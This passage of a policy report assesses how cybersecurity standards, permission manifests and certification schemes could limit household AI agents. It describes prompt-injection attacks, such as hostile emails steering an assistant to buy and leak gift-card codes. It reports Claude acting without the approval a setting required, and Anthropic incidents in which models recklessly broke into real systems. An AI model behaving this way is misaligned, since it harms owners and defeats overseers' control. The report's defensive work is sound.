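A four-digit PIN with a one-hour wait after three wrong tries meets the draft's basic level, which allows an attacker at most a 1% chance of success a day. If each try takes three seconds, an attacker gets three guesses every 3,609 seconds, or about 72 a day. With 10,000 possible codes, the chance of success is about 0.7% a day. A function with a medium or high impact that people can reach over the internet needs a stronger check. If the assistant relies on a PIN alone for such a function, the chance must not exceed 1 in 100,000 over a year. With the same waiting time, an attacker would get about 26,200 guesses in a year, so the PIN would need ten digits.

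The draft sets no comparable limits on what the assistant does once it has accepted a request, such as a maximum payment or a maximum number of messages per hour. Its list of data types includes calendars, contacts, notes and health data, but has no category for email or payment details. These omissions are understandable in a standard for devices that mostly play music and switch on lights, but they would leave large gaps if the standard were applied to the household assistant.

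Even the draft's least-privilege requirement mostly limits access to the assistant, rather than the assistant's access to other systems. It allows the assistant's authorisation policy to grant only the permissions its intended purpose requires, but ETSI defines an authorisation policy as one that describes the rights of people and other entities over the assistant's data and functions. The accompanying example of revoking a permission is an administrator withdrawing another user's rights. An inspector who followed these definitions would check whether a child can change a parent's settings, and could pass an assistant that had far more access to the parent's mailbox than it needed.

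Other parts of the draft are more promising because they limit what the assistant can do to the world around it. For example, ETSI gives a function that controls another product the same impact class as that product, so an assistant that can unlock the front door has to meet stricter requirements than one that can only dim a lamp. This is a workable way to grade an agent by its most harmful permission. But the extra requirements are largely stronger identity checks and fuller logs, and neither would stop the assistant from following instructions in a hostile email.

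The rules on microphones are stricter. A voice assistant that listens continuously for an event, such as its wake word, must not send audio over the internet until it detects that event. The owner must also be able to switch off the microphone or camera, and on a physical device only a control on the device itself may switch it back on. An app can therefore switch the microphone off but not back on. A similar rule would suit an agent's permissions. The agent could lower its own payment limit at any time, but only the owner could raise it, using a settings page that the agent's browser can't open.

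The draft's logging rule for medium-impact assistants is sensible for devices but can miss the main risk for an agent. It requires assistants whose most harmful function has a medium impact to log unsuccessful attempts to gain access to data or functions, but not successful ones in general. This would record an intruder's wrong password guesses, but it could miss the gift-card attack, in which every access succeeds. An agent needs the rule for high-impact assistants, which must log all attempts, successful or not.

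The retention periods would also be short for a busy agent. A high-impact assistant must be able to keep records for 28 days, but it may discard them sooner once it has created 1,000 newer ones or warned the user. An assistant that made 200 tool calls a day could lose the record of an attack within a week. The draft also gives users an easy way to turn logging off, since Annex I requires an opt-out. For an agent, the model should not be able to change that setting.

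In its analysis of home assistants, ETSI lists nineteen threats, from tampering with stored data to power cuts, and judges the remaining risk of each acceptable once the listed measures are in place. Prompt injection is not on the list. The nearest entry is a threat actor who misuses a harmful function, and the measures against it include access control, authentication, least privilege and logging. These are good defences against a stranger who speaks to the assistant or attacks its app, but the identity checks achieve very little when a stranger's instructions arrive in the owner's email, because the assistant is already acting for the owner.

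### Why input validation fails for text

The input validation requirement seems like the natural defense against prompt injection. ETSI defines input validation as a function that "rejects input data if it does not meet an accepted pattern". The draft's example is a form that asks for a year of birth. The software checks that the answer is a whole number between 1900 and the current year. It can reject anything else as an error without interpreting what it means.

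An email has no such pattern. The owner's sister could properly write, "Please buy two gift cards and send me the codes." The same sentence becomes an attack only if a stranger wrote it and the assistant obeys. Whether the assistant should act depends on who sent the message, what the owner asked for and what the sentence means, and a format rule can't determine any of these. ETSI acknowledges part of this difficulty in a note to the requirement, where it says that the acceptable pattern is less specific when an input serves a broad purpose. An assistant that will read any email has about the broadest purpose possible.

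The draft's second method, for cases where validation is not enough, is sanitisation, which removes or alters the dangerous parts of an input before another program uses it. If a person types a database command into a box meant for a name, the software can strip out the characters that would make the database treat the text as a command. For databases, developers can do even better by sending the command and the name separately, so that the database never processes the name as a command.

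Neither remedy transfers well to a language model. Instructions to a model are made of the same ordinary words as everything else it reads, so there are no special characters to remove. The developer can label the email as untrusted and train the model to ignore instructions inside it, but the label and the email still reach the model together as text, and the model may follow the email's instructions anyway. A filter can remove white text from a white background and block familiar attack phrases, but an attacker can then use visible text and different words. Testers can measure how often such attacks succeed, but a low success rate is a different kind of assurance from a form that cannot accept an out-of-range year.

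Validation works much better on the tool calls that the model proposes. A tool call is also an input, to the host, and it has a fixed structure. A payment call contains a payee, an amount and a currency, so ordinary software can check that the amount is below €100 and that the payee is on a list the owner approved. EN 303 645 already requires validation of data that programs pass to one another, so a certifier would not have to extend that requirement far to cover tool calls.

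These checks also have limits. A €100 ceiling would stop a €5,000 transfer, but the host can't tell €40 of gift cards from €40 of groceries if both come from the same approved shop. A tighter rule might ban gift cards, or require the owner's approval for any purchase made after the assistant has read a message from an unknown sender. Such rules make the assistant less convenient, but they address the gap Surapani and colleagues identified in controls on combinations of permitted actions, and an inspector could check them without predicting what the model will do.

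### ETSI's baseline for AI systems

ETSI has a separate standard for AI, EN 304 223, *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025). ETSI published the text as a technical specification, TS 104 223, in April 2025 and adopted it as a European Standard on 8 December 2025. The standard sets out thirteen principles that run from design to disposal. It assigns duties mainly to developers, who create or adapt a model or system, and to system operators, who deploy and maintain it. The company behind the household assistant would probably be both.

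This standard covers permissions on other systems, which the device baselines mostly do not. When an AI system interacts with other systems or data sources, its developers and operators must ensure that its permissions on those systems are "only provided as required for functionality and are risk assessed". The rule covers both internal and external systems, so it applies to the assistant's rights at the email provider and the bank, which least privilege on a device does not cover.

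Other provisions would be useful for agents. Developers must manage the risks of models with functions the system doesn't need. ETSI gives the example of a model that can handle several kinds of media in a system that uses only one. An active payment tool in an assistant that only manages a calendar would be similar. Operators must log system and user actions. If a company relies on human oversight to control a risk, it must build and verify technical measures that make the oversight effective. An approval button that owners press by reflex would be weak evidence of effective oversight.

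ETSI warns in the standard that "a higher level of risk will remain in AI systems" even after companies apply controls. It requires developers who find a threat they can't resolve to tell the operators, who must tell the users. The assistant's maker would therefore have to warn its customers that the assistant may follow instructions hidden in an email. The warning would give buyers a reason to keep the payment limit low, though it wouldn't make the product safe.

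The document's introduction lists "indirect prompt injection" among the risks that set AI apart from traditional software, but no later provision mentions it. The attacks that ETSI names for threat modelling are data poisoning, which corrupts the training data, and two methods of extracting information about that data. These mainly concern companies that train models. A start-up that rents a model and connects it to mailboxes has more to fear from instructions hidden in emails. The general duty to design systems that withstand adversarial attacks would cover prompt injection, but it gives an assessor no measure of success.

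A deeper problem with the phrase "as required for functionality" is that the maker decides what the functionality is. The purpose tests in Annex I and the draft for home assistants have the same problem. A smart lock has a narrow purpose, so an inspector can easily see that it doesn't need its owner's contacts. But if a company describes its agent as a general assistant for all household business, almost any permission becomes necessary, so the requirement would be weakest for the agents with the most power.

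A scheme could reduce this problem by applying the test to each task instead of the whole product. For example, paying the electricity bill requires access to recent messages from one company and permission to pay it once. The assistant could receive those rights when the owner makes the request and lose them when the task ends. Some services don't offer permissions that narrow, and the software still has to work out which rights a request needs. If the model chooses them after reading a hostile email, the attacker may influence the choice. The host should therefore fix the rights before the model opens any outside material and ask the owner before adding more.

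ETSI did not write EN 304 223 for the Cyber Resilience Act, so following it does not bring the presumption of conformity, but a voluntary certificate could still use it. ETSI's companion document, TS 104 216, explains how to assess systems against the standard. Assessors would need to add firm limits for each type of tool, because two competent people could easily disagree about which permissions an assistant requires.

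### Which standards the household assistant could use

The draft for home assistants is not yet a harmonised standard. According to cyberresilienceact.eu's *What the 17 draft CRA product standards require* (2026), public comment on all 17 drafts had closed by 11 November 2026 and the formal vote was still to come. Until the EU cites a standard in its Official Journal, a manufacturer that follows it gets no presumption of conformity.

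The household assistant may well count as a home assistant, because giving its owner access to other services can be enough, even if it controls no devices. If it instead falls into the default class, none of the 17 drafts covers it as a product. Its maker would then depend on EN 40000, a general series that the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC are preparing for all products under the Act. The consultancy Compliance & Risks (2026) describes four core parts of the series: vocabulary, principles for cyber resilience, vulnerability handling and generic security requirements.

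The vocabulary and the principles are the furthest along. CEN and CENELEC completed formal approval of both in early October 2026 and scheduled ratification for 2 November, according to the consultancy IBF Solutions (2026). The principles, EN 40000-1-2, had gone out for comment a year earlier as CEN-CENELEC's draft *Cybersecurity requirements for products with digital elements* (2025). An agent maker needs the generic security requirements more, because they should show what a product without its own standard has to do, but the standards bodies were still drafting them in March 2026.

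Another ETSI draft, *Cybersecurity requirements for Virtualisation Execution Stack (VES) and Container Execution Stack (CES)*, could help indirectly. It covers software that runs programs in isolation from the rest of a computer. A maker could build the assistant's sandbox on a product certified to this standard, and the certificate would support the claim that the sandbox isolates the assistant. The maker would still have to show that it had not put the owner's card details inside the sandbox.

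Annex I leaves standards writers considerable freedom. cyberresilienceact.eu counted roughly a hundred requirements in the draft for boot managers, the programs that start an operating system, and about two dozen in the draft for security monitoring systems, although both drafts implement the same fourteen legal requirements. A future standard for agents could use that freedom without changing the law. For example, the duty to reduce the impact of incidents could support a payment limit that holds even when the model has followed a hostile instruction. In the draft for home assistants, ETSI used that duty mainly to restrict programs running on the same hardware and to keep devices working when power or network capacity runs short.

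## Declaring and enforcing network and tool access in advance

Software can enforce an agent's payment limit only if someone has written the limit in a form the software can read. Device makers already have a standard format for network limits, called Manufacturer Usage Description (MUD). With MUD, the maker of a light bulb can publish a list of the connections the bulb needs, so that the owner's network can block all others. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), an internet standards body, published MUD as RFC 8520 in March 2019.

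A permission manifest is a machine-readable list, published in advance, of the tools and network destinations a product needs. A MUD file is one kind of manifest, but it covers only network destinations, and a manifest for an agent would have to cover tools too.

### How MUD works

A light bulb may need to reach one online service so that its owner can control it from a phone. It has no reason to contact a news site or the refrigerator. Lear, Droms and Romascanu (2019), in *Manufacturer Usage Description Specification*, use this example and set out the usual order of steps:

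1. The bulb joins the network and announces a web address, often in the same message that asks the router for a network address.
2. The router passes the web address to a program called the MUD manager, which may run on the router itself.
3. The manager downloads the maker's file from that address and checks its digital signature.
4. The manager may ask whoever runs the network to approve the bulb.
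5. The manager turns the file into access rules and loads them onto the router.
6. The router lets the listed traffic through and blocks everything else until the bulb disconnects.

The file can list specific servers or a class of devices, such as other devices from the same manufacturer. Classes are useful because the manufacturer can't know the addresses used in each customer's home. By default, the bulb is also allowed to use the local services that look up internet names and provide the time.

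Because the router applies these rules, they hold even if malware such as Mirai takes over the bulb. Likewise, software outside the model should enforce an agent's limits.

The signature identifies who vouches for the list but doesn't show that the list is correct or short. Lear and colleagues describe the contents as "not directives, but suggestions", since the person who runs the network makes the final decision. A certifier could add the missing review by checking that each entry serves one of the product's functions.

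Lear and colleagues exclude general-purpose computers from MUD because their makers can't foresee a specific communication pattern. They add that MUD alone doesn't suit even a single-purpose device if it communicates very broadly. These limits matter more for agents, because an assistant that can open any website is more like a general-purpose computer than a single-purpose device such as a light bulb.

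### Profiles for real devices

Before manufacturers had published any MUD files, Hamza, Ranathunga and colleagues (2018) made their own in *Clear as MUD*. They recorded the traffic of 28 consumer devices for six months and wrote a tool that turned the recordings into MUD files. A fixed set of rules was enough for 22 of the devices. A blood pressure monitor, for example, looked up the name of one server and sent its readings there.

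Some other devices had fixed functions but needed loose rules. A TP-Link camera needed to connect to an arbitrary range of internet addresses because it used a protocol that helps a phone stream video directly from the camera. Hamza and colleagues note that a manufacturer could tighten such a profile by running the service on a fixed set of servers. A product's design therefore affects how well anyone can restrict it.

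The Amazon Echo, the device in the study most like an agent, had destinations that were even harder to define in advance, because its owner can add new skills. It contacted a light-bulb company's website to control a bulb in the laboratory, and a news site when somebody asked for the news. Hamza and colleagues concluded that the manufacturer of such a device can't list its destinations beforehand.

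NIST also tried MUD on home and small-business networks, with Cisco and CableLabs among the participants. A draft of NIST's *Securing Small-Business and Home Internet of Things (IoT) Devices* reported that the network could automatically allow a device only the traffic it needed, so the mechanism works if the device's MUD file is correct. Ranganathan, Barker and colleagues (2021) published the final volume of results under the same title.

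An accurate file is difficult to write. *Methodology for Characterizing Network Behavior of Internet of Things Devices* (Watrobski, Souppaya and colleagues, 2025) divides accuracy into comprehensiveness, listing everything the device may need, and correctness, listing nothing else. A bulb may use the network differently depending on whether its owner speaks to it, taps an app or presses a switch. Set-up, normal use, software updates and removal can also each produce different traffic. Watrobski and colleagues warn that even the manufacturer may be unable to make the file completely accurate.

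A manufacturer that writes its own access file has a reason to list more access than the device needs. A missing entry breaks the product and brings complaints, but customers never notice the security gap left by an unnecessary one.

A profile built from recorded traffic can also be wrong. According to Lotto, Almenhali and colleagues (2026) in *From Source Code to Network Profile*, representative recordings can take four to six months and may still miss rare events, such as a connection the device makes only after a failure. If malware infects the device during the recording, the profile may permit the malware's traffic. Their tool, AutoMUD, examines a product's source code instead. A language model helps interpret the code, ordinary software selects which findings become rules, and each rule links back to the code behind it. An inspector could use those links to ask why a product needs a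 given connection. For an agent, the same method could find the destinations built into the host and its tools, but not the websites the model will choose to visit.

### Why few manufacturers publish profiles

MUD is still uncommon more than seven years after its publication. In September 2026, Lotto, Almenhali and colleagues described its adoption as limited, mainly because writing and maintaining accurate files takes so much knowledge. *Closing the Loop* (2026) cites a 2020 survey that found most commercial manufacturers publish no MUD files. *Defining the Behavior of IoT Devices Through the MUD Standard*, a review of the research, found strong interest from universities, industry and standards bodies but little real-world deployment.

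Manufacturers have little incentive to write the file, because they pay for it and their customers gain nothing unless their routers can use it. Router makers, in turn, have little reason to add the feature while so few devices have files. A certification scheme could change this by requiring a manifest from every certified product. Enforcement is easier for agents, because the company that writes the manifest usually writes the host as well and can enforce much of the manifest without waiting for router makers to add support.

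MUD also doesn't reliably tie a profile to the right device. *FIDEM* (Lotto, Sciancalepore and colleagues, 2026) explains that the web addresses of MUD files are public, so a hijacked device can announce the address of the file for a product with wider access. The manager checks that the file is genuine, but not that it belongs to the device. The standard offers a safer method based on device certificates, but the researchers found no available implementation that supported it. They propose a cryptographic proof of the device's identity, which added about five milliseconds to the joining process on a small commercial chip.

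An agent's manifest would need the same link. Otherwise, a malicious program could present the certified manifest of a well-known assistant to a shop or a bank, which already have trouble identifying the agents that contact them.

### Declarations for agents

A router can detect that the household assistant has connected to the email provider, but encryption hides whether the assistant is searching for a bill or deleting the whole mailbox. The host therefore has to enforce the rules about tools. If the assistant runs in the cloud, its traffic to the provider never passes through the owner's router, so the maker has to enforce the rules about destinations on its own servers.

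MCP already has a basic form of declaration. When a host connects to an MCP server, it can request a list of the server's tools, with each tool's name, description and accepted inputs. The server can add hints, for instance that a tool only reads data, but under the MCP specification, hosts are to treat these hints as untrusted unless they trust the server. The list shows which tools the model may call but doesn't restrict what the server does after a call, so a tool described as reading a shopping list could also copy it to an advertiser.

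Skills, which are packages of instructions and sometimes programs that explain to an agent how to do a task, are less predictable. The model chooses the tools while it works, so the same skill can lead to different tool calls on different days. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) studied OpenClaw, a popular open-source agent, and three similar systems. Marketplaces for such agents offer more than a million skills, and in February 2026 the security service VirusTotal documented hundreds of malicious ones. The Agent Skills format has an experimental field for tools that a skill may use without asking. Listing a tool there removes a check, and the list limits the skill only if the host also blocks every tool that isn't on it.

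*A2AS* (Neelou, Novikov and colleagues, 2025) proposes behaviour certificates, which are closer to an enforced manifest. An agent's developer would list the tools, files and commands the agent may use, and a control in the agent's software would check its actions against the list. In one example, an attacker hides an instruction telling an invoice-processing assistant to replace the supplier's bank account number with the attacker's own. A certificate that limits the assistant to reading would prevent it from scheduling the payment. It would also prevent the assistant from paying genuine invoices, which the company may need it to do.

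"Certificate" has a weaker meaning here than in device security, because an organisation can inspect an agent and sign the certificate itself, with no outside body involved. Neelou and colleagues acknowledge that a badly configured certificate can create a false sense of security.

Progent, a policy system, checks calls more finely. It wraps around an agent's tools and tests each call against rules written in a small purpose-built language. A maker could use it to enforce the household assistant's limits on amounts and payees. Conseca, another policy system, generates a policy to suit the task's context. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (Villa, Kohno and colleagues, 2026) contrasts Conseca's two-agent design with Progent, which lets users update the policy in response to prompts.

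A policy that changes with every task can be much narrower than a fixed one, but a certifier can't inspect policies that don't exist yet. The certifier could instead approve the maximum permissions an agent may have, and a system like Conseca could set tighter limits for each task.

Where the rules are enforced matters as much as what the rules are. Pirch and colleagues compare the model to an untrusted user of a computer, and the host to the operating system that controls what the user may do. None of the four agents they tested properly separated these roles. All four ran their file-access controls with the same privileges as the code that processes incoming text, so an attacker who took over that code could also defeat the controls. Security advice in an agent's instruction files was weaker still, because later text could override it. Some of these agents can also rewrite their own code.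 A manifest should therefore be stored where the agent can't edit it, and a separate program should enforce it.

*How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) reviewed 21 proposed systems that let users set an agent's permissions. Twelve reduced the work for users, eleven stated their rules formally, and twelve enforced them without relying on an AI's judgement. No system fully achieved all three, and none came with a proof that its enforcement code was correct. Experts surveyed for *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) ranked permission frameworks for agents third in importance among the field's priorities, though one of the paper's authors runs a start-up that sells tools for overseeing agents.

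### How five commercial agents ask for permission

Michael and Roesner also tried five commercial products in May and June 2026: the Claude and ChatGPT chatbots, the desktop agents Claude Cowork and Codex, and ChatGPT's agent mode, which operates a remote browser. They set permissions as an ordinary user would, gave the agents tasks and watched what happened.

The ChatGPT chatbot asked for approval before every action that a permission covered, which is safe but tiring. The researchers found no way to approve actions in advance. They also found no way to set permissions for the remote browser in agent mode. ChatGPT used Gmail there without asking, although the chatbot needed permission to do so.

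The Claude chatbot let users choose "Always allow", "Needs approval" or "Blocked" for each permission. Claude once created an email draft without asking, even though "Needs approval" was selected, and the technical record of the call showed that no approval was required. When the researchers asked why, Claude replied that it had inferred permission from their request. They found no way to turn this behaviour off except by withdrawing access to the tool.

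In Claude Cowork, the researchers could not revoke access to a folder within the app once the user had granted it, and an old session kept its permissions when they reopened it. Codex was more open about its automatic reviewer, which was off by default, but a user who switched it on had to accept it for every tool in the session.

Michael and Roesner conclude that these products tend to force users to choose between constant prompts and an AI reviewer they can barely see or control. The study covers two companies over a few weeks, both companies change their products often, and the researchers could not see the internal rules. Without access to source code, they found a setting that didn't do what its name suggested and a permission that users couldn't revoke, both faults that a certifier could look for.

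### Evidence from phone permissions

Phone apps offer the longest record of how people respond to permission requests. Every Android app contains a manifest that declares the permissions the app requests. Until 2015, Android showed this list when a user installed the app, and the user had to accept every permission or not install the app.

Requiring developers to declare an app's permissions in a manifest doesn't by itself make the manifest accurate. *Android Permissions Demystified* (Felt, Chin and colleagues, 2011) compared the declared permissions of 940 apps with what their code could use, and found that about a third of the apps requested more than they needed. Some developers had tried to request the minimum but made mistakes because the documentation was poor.

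Few users read permission lists. Felt, Ha and colleagues (2012), in *Android Permissions*, surveyed 308 Android users online and observed 25 others in a laboratory. Only 17% paid attention to permissions during an installation, and only 3% of survey respondents correctly answered all three questions about what permissions meant. These results are discouraging for any scheme that publishes an agent's manifest and leaves buyers to judge it.

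Users who accepted an app's permissions were also not necessarily happy with what the app did later. *Android Permissions Remystified* (Wijesekera, Baokar and colleagues, 2015) reports on a study that gave 36 people phones that recorded how apps used their permissions, then asked them about particular cases. At least 80% of the participants would have blocked at least one request, and together they wanted to block more than a third of the requests.

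Android 6.0, released in 2015, began asking for sensitive permissions when an app needed them. *Exploring decision making with Android's runtime permission dialogs using in-context surveys* (Bonné, Peddinti and colleagues, 2017) followed 157 users of the new system for six weeks. Participants granted 84% of requests and were comfortable with 90% of the permissions they had granted. Refusal rates ranged from 10% to 23%, depending on the type of permission.

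These results are better than the earlier ones, and they suggest that people can make reasonable decisions when a request is specific and comes at the right time. But one of the main reasons participants gave for their decisions was whether they expected the app to need the permission. That test works well when a torch app asks for a contact list, but badly for a general assistant, which owners expect to need almost everything. A request to buy gift cards from a familiar shop may look ordinary. Phone users also rarely see a given prompt again after answering it, whereas an agent may ask many times a day.

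The evidence favours giving owners only a few decisions, about actions that are rare and easy to understand. A certifier can read the rest of the manifest for them.

### A manifest for the household assistant

A short manifest for the household assistant might look like this:

```yaml
product: household-assistant
version: 1.0
default: deny

tools:
  search_mail:
    access: read only
  browse_web:
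    signed_in_accounts: none
  pay_card:
    max_per_payment: 100 EUR
    max_per_day: 200 EUR
    payees: approved by owner
  tools_added_by_owner:
    payments: same limits as pay_card

network:
  model: model.example
  search_mail: mail.example
  pay_card: payments.example
  browse_web: any public website
```

The line "default: deny" follows MUD, so the host refuses any tool or destination that the manifest leaves out. The daily limit matters because a limit on single payments would still allow ten payments of €100 within a minute. Banning signed-in accounts from the browser stops the assistant from sending mail through an open webmail page. From the entry for the model, the owner can see that some of the mail will reach the company that runs the model. Only one of the 21 systems that Michael and Roesner reviewed gives users any protection against the agent's own provider.

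Most of the entries are narrow enough to test. An inspector could ask the assistant to pay €101, delete a message or contact an unlisted payment company, and confirm that the host refuses each time. However, the last line, "Any public website", is accurate but restricts almost nothing.

This manifest would stop the assistant from emailing gift-card codes to a stranger, because the assistant has no permission to send mail. The codes could still leave through the browser, because a tool that seems only to read data can also send it. If the assistant requests a page on the stranger's server and the page's address ends with a gift-card code, the server receives the code.

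### Dangerous combinations

An agent that can read private mail, read untrusted web pages and send data out is open to theft, even though each permission is acceptable on its own. A stranger can plant an instruction where the agent will read it, telling the agent to look up something private and send it to the stranger. The programmer Simon Willison named this combination in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025).

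A certifier can't test every combination of tools. Each tool is either present or absent, so 20 tools have 1,048,576 possible combinations. Testing one a minute would take almost two years, and adding another tool would double that. The order in which an agent uses its tools can matter too, which would add more cases to test.

Sorting tools by what they make possible is far quicker. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) proposes that, within one session, an agent should have no more than two of these properties: it processes untrustworthy input, it has access to private data or sensitive systems, and it can change something or communicate externally. If a task needs all three, the agent should act only with human approval or under another reliable check. A certifier would need three yes-or-no answers for each of the 20 tools, 60 in all, and software could then flag every subset that breaks the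 rule.

The household assistant has only three tools, but they already cause difficulties.

| Tool | Untrustworthy input | Private data or sensitive systems | Changes something or communicates externally |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mail search | Yes, since anyone can send an email | Yes | No |
| Web browser without signed-in accounts | Yes | No | Yes, through the addresses it requests |
| Card payment | No | Yes | Yes |

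Any two of these tools together have all three properties, so under Meta's rule the assistant could use only one of them per session without supervision. It could compare prices with the browser, then start a new session without the web pages to order from the owner's shopping list. There, the host should pass the model only prices and product codes, since a product description could contain instructions. Paying a bill that arrived by email would always need the owner's approval. This would be inconvenient, but most households pay only a few bills a month, so the prompts would be rare enough for people to read.

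The rule doesn't make every permitted pair safe. An agent with no private data can still read a hostile web page and then flood a small company's contact form with messages. The properties are also broad. Payment limits of €5 and €5,000 get the same answer in the table, so a certifier would still need to set numerical limits.

Another approach is to track where data came from. The host labels information as it arrives, for example as private or untrusted, and carries the labels over to anything derived from it. Before each tool call, ordinary software compares the labels with the destination. The agent could then send a bank account number from the mailbox to the approved payment company, but couldn't put it in the address of an unknown website. Surapani and colleagues describe this as checking both what authority the agent has and whether the content behind the proposed action should be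 allowed to trigger its use. An email from the electricity company may supply the amount of a bill, but it shouldn't be able to add a new payee.

Labels are hard to maintain once a language model has mixed its inputs together. After the model reads a private email, anything it writes might contain something from that email, so a cautious host would have to label all of the model's later output as private and would then block a lot of harmless work. CaMeL, a research design, reduces the problem by using one model to plan the task and a second, quarantined model to process untrusted material. Neelou and colleagues object that this requires developers to restructure their applications and slows those applications down. They are promoting a rival approach, but the extra work and slowdown are real, and a small company might well prefer the Rule of Two.

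A certifier would also find the Rule of Two easier to check than data labels. It could tell from the manifest and a few tests whether the host ever opens the mailbox and the browser in the same session. To verify data labels, it would have to examine how the host handles every piece of text.

### Anthropic's four incidents

Between 30 July and 9 September 2026, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, disclosed four incidents in which its models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected the models to the internet. In one case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository, where programmers download code.

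*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) judged the models' behaviour to be misaligned. The models discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. Anthropic found no attempt at concealment in these four cases.

A network-enforced declaration suits this kind of test well. The testers could have listed the simulated machines as the only permitted destinations, and a firewall outside the models' control could have blocked the rest. The models could then have reached only the listed machines, whether or not they believed they were in a simulation.

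But the testers already thought the environment was closed. A manifest doesn't help if nobody loads it into the firewall, or if the same mistake that opens the connection also disables the rules. It would mainly have made the mistake easier to find. With a written list of allowed destinations, a small program could have tried to contact an unlisted address before each test and kept the agent from starting if the connection succeeded. Someone other than the testers could also have compared the list with the firewall's settings.

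A list of allowed destinations might not have stopped the upload of the malicious package. Software tasks often require an agent to download code from a public repository, and if a test's manifest had listed the repository for that reason, the firewall would have allowed the upload too. To block it, the manifest would have had to permit downloads but forbid uploads, and enforcing that rule would have required a proxy that could tell the two apart.

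Few consumer agents could work with a list of permitted destinations as short as the one for a closed test. An assistant that only pays bills might need three destinations, and a firewall could enforce that list as strictly as a router enforces a light bulb's profile. If the owner also wants the assistant to compare prices anywhere on the web, the firewall can do much less, and safety depends mainly on what information the host lets the browser access.

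## Testing a product before it is certified

The household assistant's manifest limits each card payment to €100. Before the assistant is certified, a tester has to check whether the host refuses a payment of €101 and how often the model follows instructions in hostile emails. Device testing has a good method for checking the payment limit, but it is much less useful for testing the model's response to hostile emails.

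### How ETSI tests a device

ETSI published TS 103 701, its method for testing products against EN 303 645, in August 2021. Testing begins with two documents from the maker. One is a questionnaire in which the maker answers "yes", "no" or "not applicable" for each provision of the standard, and justifies every answer other than "yes". The other gives technical details of the security measures the maker has claimed, such as every way a user can log in.

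The laboratory checks the questionnaire before it tests the product. A "no" to a mandatory provision means failure. The laboratory also looks for answers that can't be right, such as "not applicable" to a provision about updates when the camera has an update mechanism.

Most provisions then get a conceptual test, which examines the design described in the maker's documents, and a functional test, which examines the product itself. Suppose a camera maker states that every camera leaves the factory with its own random password. In the conceptual test, the laboratory judges whether an attacker who knew one camera's password could work out another's. In the functional test, it switches on some cameras and checks that their passwords and login pages match the description.

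An agent would need both kinds of check. Claude's unreliable "Needs approval" setting would have looked fine in a design document, and Michael and Roesner found the fault only when they used the product.

Each test ends in a pass, a fail or, if the maker provides too little information, an inconclusive verdict. One failed provision fails the whole product, but a maker that fails a recommended provision may change its answer to "no", give a justification and keep the rest of its results. ETSI points out that publishing the questionnaire alongside the verdict would give makers a reason to claim more. For agents, letting makers withdraw claims would leave a large gap because ETSI only recommends least privilege. An assistant with far more access than it needs could fail that test and still be passed once its maker withdrew the claim, so a scheme for agents would have to make least privilege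 mandatory.

The tests are also shallow by design. ETSI asks for "basic effort" against common threats and leaves out sophisticated attacks. It prescribes no tools or detailed steps and relies on the laboratory's expertise to produce a test plan. Germany's BSI found the standard and its tests too generic to apply, so it issued a guideline, TR-03173, to make them more specific. A scheme for agents would need a similar supplement, because two laboratories will probably agree on whether the assistant refuses €101 but could easily disagree on whether it needs to read the whole mailbox.

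ETSI assumes that the laboratory controls the device but not the online services behind it. That works for a camera, which does most of its work on the device. If the household assistant runs in the cloud, the host that enforces the payment limit is an online service. The laboratory could send it requests but couldn't see which version of the code answered them or whether customers get the same version. The maker would have to give the laboratory access to the host and some evidence that the tested version is the one in use.

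### Which routes rest on the maker's word

TS 103 701 lets each certification scheme decide who should do the testing. The laboratory may be an independent company, a large customer or a department of the maker itself.

Under the FCC's program, a laboratory accredited under ISO/IEC 17025, the international standard for testing laboratories, tests the product and writes a report. The manufacturer then sends the report to a label administrator, which decides whether the product may carry the Cyber Trust Mark. The manufacturer may use its own laboratory if that laboratory has the same accreditation. In that case, the administrator is the first outsider to examine the evidence, and it reviews only the report.

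LG Electronics warned that compulsory laboratory testing would create a bottleneck, and several trade groups wanted manufacturers to be able to declare their own compliance. The FCC refused, largely because of problems with Energy Star, the American label for efficient appliances. In 2010 government investigators reported that they had obtained the label for bogus products, including a petrol-powered alarm clock, when the programme relied mainly on manufacturers' honesty. Energy Star now requires outside certification. The FCC also declined to offer easier routes for low-risk products because it thought they would make the scheme too complicated.

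Laboratories can't get the necessary accreditation until the FCC adopts its standards and test procedures. Label administrators will then have six months to get their own accreditation, according to the FCC's August 2026 notice.

Singapore combines declarations and laboratory tests in one scheme with four levels, and each level includes the requirements of those below it. At level 1, the maker declares that the product meets basic requirements such as unique default passwords and software updates. At level 2, the maker also declares that it developed the product securely, for example by assessing threats and reviewing the design. At level 3, an approved laboratory analyses the product's compiled software for known weaknesses and malicious code. At level 4, the laboratory also carries out a penetration test, in which skilled testers try to break in.

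Level 3 would be useful for the assistant's app and host, but it would reveal little about the model, whose weaknesses don't appear as recognisable faults in compiled code. Level 4 is closer to what an agent needs because a penetration tester can change tactics after each failed attack, but the result depends heavily on the tester's skill and how many days of testing the maker has paid for.

Under the Cyber Resilience Act, who assesses a product depends on its class. Makers of default products may assess their own. They test the product, write the technical documentation, sign a declaration of conformity and attach the CE marking. Makers of important products in class I may do the same if they follow harmonised standards, or certain other recognised specifications, that cover the relevant requirements. Otherwise they need a notified body, as do most makers of class II products. The notified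 body either examines the design and a specimen of the product, or approves and audits the maker's system for design, production and testing. Critical products need a certificate under a European certification scheme if the Commission requires one. Makers of open-source products in either important class may assess their own products if they publish the technical documentation.

| Route | Who tests | Who checks the result | Rests on the maker's word? |
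|---|---|---|---|
| TS 103 701 as a self-assessment | The maker | Nobody, unless a scheme adds a check | Yes |
| Singapore, levels 1 and 2 | The maker | Singapore's Cyber Security Agency, from the declaration and supporting evidence | Mostly |
| Singapore, levels 3 and 4 | An approved laboratory | Cyber Security Agency | Only for the lower-level requirements |
| Cyber Trust Mark | An accredited laboratory, possibly the maker's own | A label administrator | Partly, if the laboratory is the maker's own |
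| Cyber Resilience Act, default class | The maker | Nobody before sale | Yes |
| Class I, harmonised standard followed | The maker | Nobody before sale | Yes |
| Class I without such a standard, and most of class II | The maker and a notified body | The notified body | No |

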